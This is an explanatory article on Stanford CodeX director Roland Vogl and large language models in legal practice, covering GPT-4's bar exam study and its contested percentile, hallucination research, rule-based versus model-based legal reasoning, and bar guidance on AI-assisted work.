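# Roland Vogl on large language models in legal practice after GPT-4

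## Roland Vogl, CodeX and GPT-4's bar exam result

Roland Vogl is an Austrian-trained lawyer and the executive director of CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, a field that applies computing to how people store, find and reason about law. He co-founded the centre in the mid-2000s, long before large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released an LLM called GPT-4. A day later a team with ties to CodeX announced that it could pass the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam of most US states. Vogl was not on the team, but the result brought his centre into the debate over what such models can do for lawyers, in which he has taken a cautious middle position.

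### Vogl and CodeX

Vogl earned his first law degree at Innsbruck in 1998 and a master's at Stanford in 2000, according to his faculty page, Stanford Law School's *Roland Vogl*. He had planned to return to Europe, he recalled in June 2025 on *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast by the law firm Seyfarth. Instead he joined Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley firm that laid off all its first-year lawyers after the dot-com bust and the attacks of September 2001. He then became a teaching fellow for Stanford's new master's programme in law, science and technology, and later executive director of the university's wider programme in that field.

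CodeX grew out of a workshop on bringing technology to legal questions. Vogl held it with Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist and expert in logic, and a few others, including a lawyer who had built legal databases in Rwanda. The X stands for the intersection of legal code and computer code. Vogl then had to persuade the law school's dean, Larry Kramer, to pay for researchers. He said this took effort because work on AI and law dated from the early 1980s or earlier and had already been through a "winter" of lost interest.

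Genesereth's background in logic reflects the tradition CodeX comes from. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* describes CodeX as a long-standing centre of research in computational law, the part of legal informatics that tries to automate legal reasoning. In the traditional method, a person rewrites a legal rule as explicit conditions, for example that a benefit is due if the applicant's income is below a certain sum and the household has a child. A computer can then apply the rule, and the same facts always give the same answer. An LLM instead produces an answer word by word from patterns in its training text, which makes it far more flexible with ordinary language but far less predictable. CodeX's largest recent project belonged to the older tradition. It was a three-year study of computable insurance contracts, whose terms a computer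 can read and work out for itself.

The centre's aim is broader than either method. "Legal empowerment through information technology became our guiding theme," Vogl said in a video quoted in Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX's 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership*, adding that "we have only scratched the surface". On the podcast he said this meant helping everyone in the legal system get access to the law. In practice it has also meant helping companies. The first project that really engaged him treated copyright piracy as a problem of transaction costs, in which people copied films and music because licences were too hard to get. CodeX designed an online exchange to make licensing easy, and the exchange became a company, SIPX, which the information firm ProQuest bought in 2015. Young founders also brought their ideas to the centre, including the founders of Casetext,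 the legal AI company that later took part in the bar exam study.

Vogl has commercial interests in the technology. His 2026 conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Roland Vogl*, lists him as an adviser to Clairvolex, Midpage.ai, LogicalHealth, Lawgood and MontaraAI, and as a venture partner at Antiportfolio Ventures. He co-founded Merico, which makes software engineering metrics, and sits on its board. Stanford Law School's faculty page also lists board seats at LexCheck and IPNexus. CodeX takes money from industry partners too, and a prize at its April 2026 hackathon was named after Midpage. Someone in this position stands to gain when law firms buy AI tools, so his praise for the technology warrants some skepticism, and his criticism less. However, his argument that explicit rules still matter also supports the line of research his centre has pursued for two decades.

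Vogl has said little publicly about generative AI (AI that produces text or other content). His fullest statement is in an interview on the podcast *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, where the subject comes up only with the last question. The transcript is labelled as AI-generated and contains errors, such as giving CodeX's motto as legal empowerment "for" information technology. His meaning is clear enough throughout, but the exact wording is less certain.

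Elsewhere he appears mostly as a host. LexBlog (2026) reported that he moderated a panel at a LexisNexis symposium on legal practice in the era of "agentic" AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. At a CodeX meeting that April, recorded in Stanford Law School's *ElAbogado* (2026), he questioned the makers of a Spanish service that matches people with lawyers. He asked how much testing they had done before AI agents took over work from their human lawyers, and whether people still checked the results. These questions show what concerns him, but he did not state a position in them. In his latest quoted statement, from the April 2026 conference, he speaks of an "enormous AI-driven transformation of the law" and of the need for responsible systems, which commits him to little.

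### The bar exam study

Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo posted the first version of the bar exam study on 15 March 2023. Katz is a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, and he, Bommarito and Arredondo were all affiliated with CodeX. The journal version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), tested the model on every part of the exam, where earlier work had covered only the multiple-choice questions.

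The Uniform Bar Exam lasts twelve hours over two days and carries 400 points. The 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, the six essays 120, and the two "performance tests" 80. In a performance test, the candidate receives a file of facts and a small library of legal sources and must write a lawyer's document, such as a memo. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. Roughly one human candidate in five fails on the first attempt.

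The team gave GPT-4 the questions "zero-shot", with no worked examples. For the multiple-choice part, they used an official practice exam, ran each combination of prompt and settings three times, and averaged the results. The essays and performance tests came from the real exam of July 2022. The team departed slightly from exam conditions by giving the model the parts of each question one at a time, because it gave fuller answers that way. They relied on OpenAI, GPT-4's maker, for confirmation that none of the questions had been in its training data.

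GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The human average was 68%, and random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 45.1%, and ChatGPT, a chat version of GPT-3.5, scored 49.2%. GPT-4 did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), which is also the hardest subject for people. It scored below the average student in constitutional law and torts.

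Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the written answers together, comparing them with "good" answers that state bars publish. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts. The differences from ChatGPT's answers were often in the details. One essay depended on the federal rule for expert testimony, which sets four conditions. GPT-4 covered all four, while ChatGPT left one out and discussed a rule that was not at issue. GPT-4 still miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust, got a question of federal jurisdiction wrong, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a doctrine on future interests in property that many law students struggle with.

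| Part of the exam | Maximum | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance tests | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The written points are proportional to the marks, so 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, gives 84 of 120 points and 56 of 80. GPT-4's score of 297 was 24 points above the highest pass mark in the country, while ChatGPT's was 47 points below the lowest.

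Arredondo had a direct commercial interest in this result. He was a co-founder of Casetext and its chief innovation officer, and the company had just launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. LawNext (2023) reported that Casetext had now confirmed that CoCounsel ran on GPT-4. Arredondo was therefore helping to test the model behind a product his own company was selling. This matters little for the multiple-choice score, since there is an answer key and anyone can buy the questions, but it matters more for the written answers, whose score depended on the authors' own judgement.

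### The pass and the percentile

Most of the publicity went to a different number, GPT-4's percentile rank. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 in the 10th. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported the figure to practising lawyers, and OpenAI advertised a score in the "top 10%".

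In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2023) looked for the source of that figure. OpenAI had given none, and the team's early draft mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart "generally available online". No official chart exists because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. The best-known unofficial charts come from Illinois, which released percentiles for a similar exam of its own until 2019.

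On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers, so the same score would rank much lower in July. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-timers alone. This took some assumptions. The examiners report a mean multiple-choice score of 143.8 for first-timers, and they scale the written half to match, which gives a mean total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that totals follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the curve has the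 failing share of candidates below it, the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z.

OpenAI reported a total score of 298 for GPT-4, one point above the team's figure. A score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. Martínez then excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who would go on to become lawyers.

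| GPT-4's approximate percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed (estimate) | 48 | 69 | 15 |

One passage of the paper gives the whole-exam figure among those who passed as 45 instead of 48, which makes no substantive difference. The drop in the last column is more informative, because writing is closer to a lawyer's daily work than answering multiple-choice questions.

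Martínez also doubted the marks given to GPT-4's written answers. Official graders use a detailed rubric for each question, train for the task, and first mark thirty essays blind to align their standards. Katz and colleagues had no rubric, reported no such training, and knew whose work they were marking. However, they showed blinded samples to outside lawyers, who gave marks that were as high or higher. The multiple-choice score held up much better. Martínez repeated that part of the experiment fifty times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure.

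GPT-4 therefore still passed, by a safe margin. It scored 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed 116 of the 200 written points to reach Arizona's passing score of 273. That is an average mark of about 3.5 out of 6, and GPT-4 would have failed there only if the two graders had overmarked the written work by an average of 0.7 of a mark. Martínez accepts that it passed. However, the claim that it scored in the top tenth does not hold, because it depended on comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of test takers. A fairer summary is that GPT-4 performed like a middling new lawyer overall and like a weak one on the written sections.

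It is harder to settle how much a pass reveals about legal practice. Martínez points out that the exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that an LLM trained on so much legal text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. Candidates also have no reason to aim higher than a pass. The performance test, however, does resemble a junior lawyer's assignment, and Katz and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4 could confine itself to the sources in the file. Yet even this test supplies the relevant facts and law. A practising lawyer has to research the law and gather the facts, often from a client who does not know which ones matter. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could reason through a legal problem once someone had set it out, but weak evidence that it could handle a case.

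The authors warned that GPT-4 could still invent sources and misread facts, and recommended that a person stay involved in any use of it. In Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Arredondo called the technology a powerful tool that "still requires attorney oversight" and said it was not a robot lawyer.

### Law professors as judges

By 2026 GPT-4 was several generations old, and its exact rank in 2023 was mainly of historical interest. A newer Stanford study assessed legal ability by asking experts which of two answers they preferred, without telling them who or what had written each. Vogl was not an author of this study either. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor who runs a separate lab, led it.

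In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors of contract law wrote questions of the kind that first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose forty. Some called for the facts of a case or an explanation of a doctrine, others for the policy behind a rule. Others posed new situations, such as whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Each professor answered ten questions that a colleague had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty, and NotebookLM could also consult the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

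The sixteen judges chose the AI's answer over a colleague's 75% of the time. (This figure covers only some of the study's 2,918 comparisons, because others set one AI system against the other.) Every judge favoured the AI overall, with the lowest rate at 56%. The judges flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers. Their preference for the AI was nearly as strong for the new situations as for plain recall, which is some evidence against the view that these systems merely repeat what they have read. Longer answers were more likely to win, but length and other measurable features of style did not fully explain the AI's lead.

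This design avoids the main weakness of the essay marking in the bar exam study, since the judges were blind to the source. Blinding was needed because the judges seem to have been among the paper's authors. The paper lists sixteen co-authors from fourteen law schools outside Stanford, which is exactly the make-up of the panel.

The conditions favoured the AI in one respect. The professors were to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. With more time and research they might well have beaten the AI, and clients pay for work done under conditions closer to those. The panel was also self-selected. Sixteen of the sixty invited professors took part, and a higher share of them came from top-ranked schools than in the full group. The judges recorded preferences, which do not establish that an answer was right or that a student learned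 from it. "We're not advocating for wholesale adoption of AI tutors," Nyarko said in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), though he thought blanket scepticism might be equally unwarranted.

The professors judged the answers in August 2025. To include later systems, Salinas and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the professors' majority about as often as the most typical professor did. Every system they tested did better on average than the human instructors, and Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, did best. An AI judge's ratings are weaker evidence than a law professor's, but these clearly favor the AI systems. In 2023 researchers were asking whether a model could meet the standard for entry to the profession, and they can now compare models with law instructors on short questions of basic contract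 law.

### Vogl's reaction

Vogl described the change in the June 2025 interview, before the professors' study. His host, Steve Poor, asked whether CodeX had seen ChatGPT coming. Vogl replied that some people around the centre had worked with machine learning in law for years, but "most of us were pretty surprised about this explosion". He was struck by the command of language, and called the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 "just astounding and inspiring". He also noticed from his contacts at large companies that legal technology had suddenly become a concern of top management. He mentioned the bar exam study only in passing, to say that people at Casetext had been involved, and offered no opinion on GPT-4's score or its rank.

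In the same answer he said, "I think this hype is problematic in some regards," and added that CodeX had tried to stay "somewhat neutral". His complaint was that the models sometimes make things up. He did not mention the 90th percentile figure, though it would have been a good example of the hype. That figure came from a footnote, relied on the wrong comparison group, and spread through the profession within days.

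## Hallucinations and Vogl's case for joining language models to legal rules

Vogl proposes to remedy hallucinations by guiding language models with explicit legal rules, the older technology that CodeX grew out of. Others expect better models with access to the right documents to solve most of the problem without hand-written rules. So far the evidence favours rules for long chains of precise conditions, but it gives neither view much support when a case depends on the meaning of a vague word.

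### Vogl's argument

Vogl made this argument briefly in an interview on Seyfarth's podcast. He said language models are "great for some things" but can be right most of the time and then invent an answer, which he called "really problematic, especially in the legal domain". Lawyers need answers they can rely on, and Vogl thinks deterministic, rule-based systems provide them. He therefore sees "new importance" in computational law.

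CodeX has a research group on what Vogl called the "neuro-symbolic bridge". "Neuro" refers to neural networks, the technology behind language models, and "symbolic" refers to explicit rules and facts. The group studies how rules and knowledge graphs can guide language models in legal work. A knowledge graph is a map of facts and their relations, such as which benefits an insurance policy contains and which conditions apply to each.

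Vogl contrasted reliable rules with models that are "80% sometimes" correct. He was speaking figuratively and cited no study. He did not claim that combining the two already works, and he said he would like to learn more about what law firms were experiencing with the new tools. CodeX's research page at Stanford Law School, *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, also lists as an open question whether combined systems can cope with new fields or whether people must build the rules by hand for each one.

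Vogl's argument is weakest where it moves from "deterministic" to "reliable". A deterministic program gives consistent answers, but they will be consistently wrong if someone writes a rule wrongly or enters a false fact. Consistency is still useful because a person can find the faulty rule, correct it once and know that the correction will hold. But Vogl offered no evidence on whether a combined system makes fewer mistakes than a good model alone, which is an empirical question.

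### How a combined system would decide an insurance claim

Vogl did not give an example of joining a language model to legal rules, but there is one in CodeX's insurance research. Its researchers used a simplified policy that pays a cash benefit to people hospitalized for sickness or accidental injury. The policy excludes injuries from certain activities, including police service, and anyone aged 80 or over. The customer must also have paid the premium and confirmed a medical check-up in time.

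Suppose a police officer claims after his son bites him on the ankle while he is off duty. A language model first reads the claim form and the medical records and turns them into five facts: he paid the premium, he confirmed the check-up, the cause was an accidental injury, the injury did not result from an excluded activity, and he is 45. A rule engine then applies a rule that someone wrote in advance:

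covered = premium paid AND check-up confirmed AND (sickness OR accidental injury) AND NOT (excluded activity OR aged 80 or over)

Every condition holds, so the policy covers the claim. The engine can list the conditions it checked. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar design for small consumer claims, in which unclear cases go to a person.

The decision still depends on the language model, however. If the model sees the words "police officer" and records the injury as a result of police service, the engine will reject the claim. Some purely illustrative numbers show how such errors add up. If the model extracts each fact correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all five facts are right is

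0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

About one claim in ten would then contain a wrong fact. With twenty facts, it would be one in three. Real errors will not be fully independent, since one confusing letter can cause several wrong facts, and some errors are harmless (recording the officer's age as 54 would change nothing). Even so, a system with a perfect rule engine can still reach the wrong result if the facts it is given are wrong.

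CodeX's three-year project on computable contracts dealt mainly with the rules. According to CodeX, its insurance initiative aimed to make such contracts the industry's standard. In 2023, *Exploring Technologies for Automating Insurance Contracts Reasoning*, by Ancellin, Carlson and Doulcet, still presented language models and computable contracts as separate options, each with benefits and drawbacks.

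Ma, Careme and Carlson (2024), in *Comparative Perspectives on Deploying Computable Contracts*, report that CodeX built a system for a single policy, Stanford's student health insurance, and fully encoded only its general conditions and some of its more complex benefits. CodeX ran the system separately from the campus health service, which worried about who would be responsible if it misinformed a student. CodeX's partner, the insurer AXA, uses computable contracts on a much larger scale. Its software checks coverage for motor and home assistance in several European countries, a business with about 1.5 million claims a year. AXA's use is good evidence that computable contracts are practical, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because the paper gives claim volumes and no error rates.

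They also concede that CodeX could not encode hundreds of policies without a great deal of human labour. The need for this labour has always been the main weakness of rule-based systems, and it is why CodeX became interested in having language models write the rules as well as extract the facts.

### The case for better models

Arredondo, the Casetext co-founder who worked on the bar exam study, argued for general models in his 2023 interview with Stanford Law School. He said that GPT-4's gains came more from its scale than from any extra training on law, and that it outperformed smaller models that had such training. He was comparing language models with each other, not with rule engines, so he did not directly contradict Vogl. But the same reasoning counts against hand-written rules, because the next general model may outperform what specialists built for the last one.

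Two later developments strengthened this position. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived in late 2024. Legal vendors also adopted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches documents such as statutes and court decisions, and the model answers from the results. The model no longer has to rely on memory, and the user can check its sources.

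A strong reasoning model with good retrieval could read an insurance policy afresh for each claim, so nobody would have to translate the policy into code or update the code when the wording changed. On this view, the errors that worried Vogl in 2025 are limited to models that will soon be replaced.

### How often legal AI hallucinates

The best-known measurements come from Stanford's RegLab, a separate group led by law professor Daniel Ho. In its first study, the group asked general-purpose models some 800,000 questions with answers it could check automatically, such as who wrote a given opinion. The models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time, Ho said in Stanford Law School's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* (2025). CodeX gave Ho its 2026 prize partly for this work, according to Stanford Law School.

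The second study tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval, including some that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations. The researchers wrote legal research questions and checked by hand whether each answer was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Demir (2026) also reports this range in *Commit or Abstain?*.

The dispute with the vendors was partly about what counts as a hallucination. Some vendors counted an answer as one only if the case it cited did not exist. Ho's counterexample was Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge whom a Stanford professor had once put in a footnote as a joke. When the researchers asked for Wilgarten's opinions, one tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that Wilgarten did not write. This was not a hallucination by those vendors' definition, so a tool could be free of hallucinations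 in their sense and still misattribute real cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more generally that a citation is reliable only if the source supports the claim for the right court, place and date.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected with more justification that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law tool instead of the Westlaw tool meant for this kind of research. The researchers replied that the company had denied them access to the Westlaw tool. When they got access, it had the highest error rate of the group, at about a third.

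These figures describe products from 2023 and 2024. In early 2025 Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and several co-authors published a randomised trial of newer products. Law students completed six legal tasks with the reasoning model o1-preview, with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality and speed of the students' work. The reasoning model added depth but also some hallucinations, while students with the retrieval tool produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. The trial is probably the best single piece of evidence for the rival view, and for retrieval in particular, but it did not include a rule-based tool, so it cannot show that rules are unnecessary.

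Later studies show uneven progress. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model to draft 92 legal documents. GPT-3.5 models invented or misnamed around 25% of the cases they cited. The rate was only 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. This is a large improvement overall, but it undermines the assumption that each new model will be more accurate than the last. Search helps with checking as well as drafting. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted in legal briefs, though its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

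Demir tested what language models do when no correct answer is available. In the original test, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks, from five options, the holding (the point of law a case decided) that the court cited. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none" to every question. When no holding fitted, six language models still chose one between 38% and 86% of the time. The best of them had scored 88% on the original test, so a model can answer most legal questions correctly and still pick a wrong answer when no right one is offered. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

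In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out legal tasks in several steps, the best system hallucinated at least once in 89% of its runs. This figure is not comparable with error rates for single answers because it covers whole runs, but one early error can spoil a long piece of legal work. Vogl's diagnosis therefore still holds, although his "80%" would greatly overrate some systems and underrate others.

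### Tests of models with rules

The test closest to Vogl's proposal comes from a team that included three CodeX researchers. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models the simplified hospital policy and nine claims, including the off-duty police officer's. The models first answered directly, then translated the policy and the claims into logical rules without help, and finally worked from an expert's list of the facts a claim would contain. The team also tried the guided method on two harder sections of the Stanford student policy, both about fertility treatment.

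| Average accuracy | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple policy, direct answers | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Simple policy, rules without help | 60% | 63% | 89% |
| Simple policy, rules with guidance | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Reproductive technology, rules with guidance | 56% | 72% | 95% |
| Infertility cover, rules with guidance | 37% | 47% | 87% |

*The first two rows used the preview version of o1.

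The comparison that produced the perfect scores unfairly favored rules. In the guided tests, people had already translated the claims into code, so the models skipped the important step of extracting facts from ordinary language. When they answered directly, five of the seven models got the same two claims wrong in all ten trials, and both claims depended on how to describe the cause of an injury. These five models were perfectly consistent, which shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate.

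The results do show that a strong reasoning model can write useful rules with expert help, and that a weaker one often cannot. Kant reported in *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI* that, in an earlier CodeX test, rules written by o1-preview gave the right decision 83% of the time, compared with 27% for rules written by GPT-4o. Better models also strengthen Vogl's case, because they make rules easier to write. Kant also asked whether a reasoning model could skip the rules and decide claims directly. He objected that this would cost more and be harder to check, but did not say it would be less accurate.

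*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) reports the strongest result in favor of rules. Sójka and Kowalczyk's company, Delos AI, uses a language model once to translate a contract into a set of rules, which people then review. For each transaction, a small model then picks the relevant clause and the rule engine computes the result. On 400 simulated transactions under four real contracts, the system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, which read the whole contract each time.

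Most of the difference came from a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the scores were 98% and 46%. On a simple energy contract, the scores were 100% and 99%. The language models typically erred by applying the wrong condition, for example by charging a shipment the rate for a different weight class. They almost never got the arithmetic wrong.

Sójka and Kowalczyk were testing their own product, and they admit that retrieval would have made the rival models stronger. The transactions were also clean data, with no letters or medical records to interpret. Any mistake in the original translation would repeat in every transaction until someone noticed it. Still, the 52-point gap on the transport contract is too large for these details to explain. Vogl's preference for rules has good support for contracts with many precise conditions.

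### Words that rules cannot settle

Much of the law is less precise than a freight tariff. A driver must take "reasonable care", for example, but no list of conditions defines exactly what that requires. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured. Researchers in computational law have known about the problem for decades, and Anne Gardner, who shared the CodeX prize in 2024, explored it in a 1987 book, according to Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw at 11* (2024). Delos AI's system cannot handle "reasonable care" at all.

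Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, illustrate the difficulty with the classic rule "No vehicles in the park". A rule-based program can ask its user whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but then the user has to answer the hard question. An engineer can instead add a rule in advance that bicycles are vehicles, but then the program will also keep out a small child's bicycle, which a sensible park keeper would let through.

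A combined system can pass the question to a language model instead. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) tried this in *Machina Pauliana* with a Dutch law that lets the administrator of a bankrupt estate cancel earlier deals that harmed creditors. They wrote the structure of the law as rules and left three open-textured questions to language models: whether the deal was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether the parties knew or should have known that it would.

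The system reached the court's verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model. It handled the first two questions fairly well but the question of knowledge badly. Giving the models earlier judgments made no clear difference, which is also discouraging for advocates of retrieval.

In one case, a model placed a 2005 deal within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, and the rule engine correctly rejected this. In another, two models cited the same earlier judgment but reached opposite conclusions about whether creditors had suffered, a disagreement that no date check can resolve. The sample was tiny and consisted mostly of hard cases, and Boven and colleagues did not test a language model without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped overall.

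Experienced lawyers also disagree about such questions. Nyarko, who led the blind study of law professors, and his Stanford colleague Megan Ma asked 12 of them to review a dozen contracts. All 12 thought the contracts were bad, but their reasons did not overlap, according to Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write down rules for a good contract or train a model to recognise one. It matters much less for the narrower question of whether an insurance policy covers a claim, because the policy itself supplies most of the conditions. Vogl's argument is therefore much stronger for insurance coverage than for legal judgement in general, a distinction he did not draw in the interview.

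### What would settle the dispute

Ho, Nyarko and their co-authors argue that the legal profession has little public information about how well its most common commercial AI tools perform, Stanford Law School reports. Vendors often don't publish their test data, and independent testing is expensive because lawyers have to grade the answers. Law firms are mostly buying these tools without independent review.

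A decisive test would use real insurance claims in their original form, including the letters and medical records, under policies that neither system had seen before. One system would be the best available reasoning model, with retrieval and the ability to write and run its own code. The other would use the same model to extract the facts and a rule engine to decide the claim. Several lawyers would judge every claim independently, to separate clear cases from those on which experts disagree. The researchers would then count how often each system decided wrongly, passed a case to a person, or changed its answer when given the same claim again. The costs would have to include the hours people spent writing and correcting the rules.

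The researchers should also repeat the test with each new generation of models. If Vogl is right, the rules should keep an advantage large enough to justify the labour they require. If the advantage shrinks towards zero, even on contracts as complex as the transport agreement, those who favour relying on better models instead will have been right.

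## Explanation and the lawyer's responsibility for AI-assisted work

Vogl thinks lawyers will take responsibility for AI-assisted work only if they can explain the reasoning behind it. The professional rules also make the lawyer responsible, but they mainly require the lawyer to check the work, which is often possible without knowing how the software produced it. Vogl's link between explanation and responsibility is most convincing when software has left something out, and in courts, where the losing side is entitled to know why it lost.

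### Vogl on reasons and risk

In the last minutes of his June 2025 interview with Seyfarth, Vogl called explainability critical in legal settings. He said deep learning is "so deep you don't know anymore how things happen". Poor replied that early AI products could not explain their results, which had made lawyers nervous. Vogl agreed and said that giving explanations and citing the reasons for a decision are part of what lawyers offer their clients. "The buck stops with the lawyer," he added, and lawyers accept that risk only if they can explain themselves and their reasoning.

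Eight years earlier he had stressed the opposite risk. In an episode of the podcast LegalMeets, released by Legaler on 11 October 2017, he said that lawyers who cannot use technology might one day put clients at such a disadvantage that "it might be considered malpractice". He meant legal technology in general, since ChatGPT came out five years later. In *Talking Tech with CodeX* (Vogl and Ashe), an interview that probably dates from 2019, he called ignoring technology "a huge risk for any lawyer". He also dismissed the "robolawyer" as mostly hype and expected software to take over lawyers' more mundane tasks.

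Avoiding one of these risks can increase the other. Suppose a client has a week to review 10,000 documents. A lawyer who reads them all will miss the deadline or charge more than the case is worth. Using a language model would let the lawyer finish in time, but the lawyer may be unable to explain why it set a particular document aside. As the models improve, refusing to use them becomes harder to justify, and lawyers also have more output to vouch for.

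Lawyers who avoid AI are still unlikely to face malpractice liability for it. A client would have to prove that a reasonably careful lawyer would have used AI and that using it would have changed the result. That is hard to prove while careful lawyers still disagree about when to use it.

### What the professional rules require

Each US state regulates its own lawyers, mostly through a version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. In July 2024 the association applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion does not bind the states, but it has been influential. The Alabama State Bar, for example, cites it in its own opinion and takes the view that existing duties apply to AI as a new setting and that AI creates no new ones.

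The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand roughly what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Opinion 512 also accepts that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, which comes close to what Vogl predicted in 2017. Confidentiality requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters the client's information into a tool that learns from its users, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Managers must set policies and train their staff. The duty of candour requires lawyers to make no false statements of law or fact to the court and to correct any they have made. A lawyer who spends fifteen minutes getting AI to draft a pleading can bill for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the work would once have taken.

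Newer guidance deals mostly with AI agents. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents at the state supreme court's request, warns that competent lawyers must keep control of strategy as well as catch invented cases. They must oversee more autonomous systems more closely and never let an agent file a document or communicate with a court on its own. Oregon's bar is more permissive about a lower-stakes task, allowing agents to deal with prospective clients subject to conditions, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).

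Florida may go further than California. A proposed Florida Bar opinion says AI agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims, as Robert (2026) reported on 3 December in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. A final vote is unlikely before spring. The proposal also asks lawyers to warn clients that their own chats with an AI service may not be privileged, in which case an opponent could obtain them. A federal court in New York has already ruled that such chats are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026).

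Bar groups disagree about whether the existing rules are enough. In contrast to Alabama's view, a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework for AI within the Model Rules, as Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported.

### Invented cases in court

The first famous failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline in New York, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had relied on ChatGPT to confirm that a case was real. When neither Avianca nor the judge could find the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed texts of them, also generated by ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but the lawyers had failed to check its output and then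 stood by it after the court questioned it.

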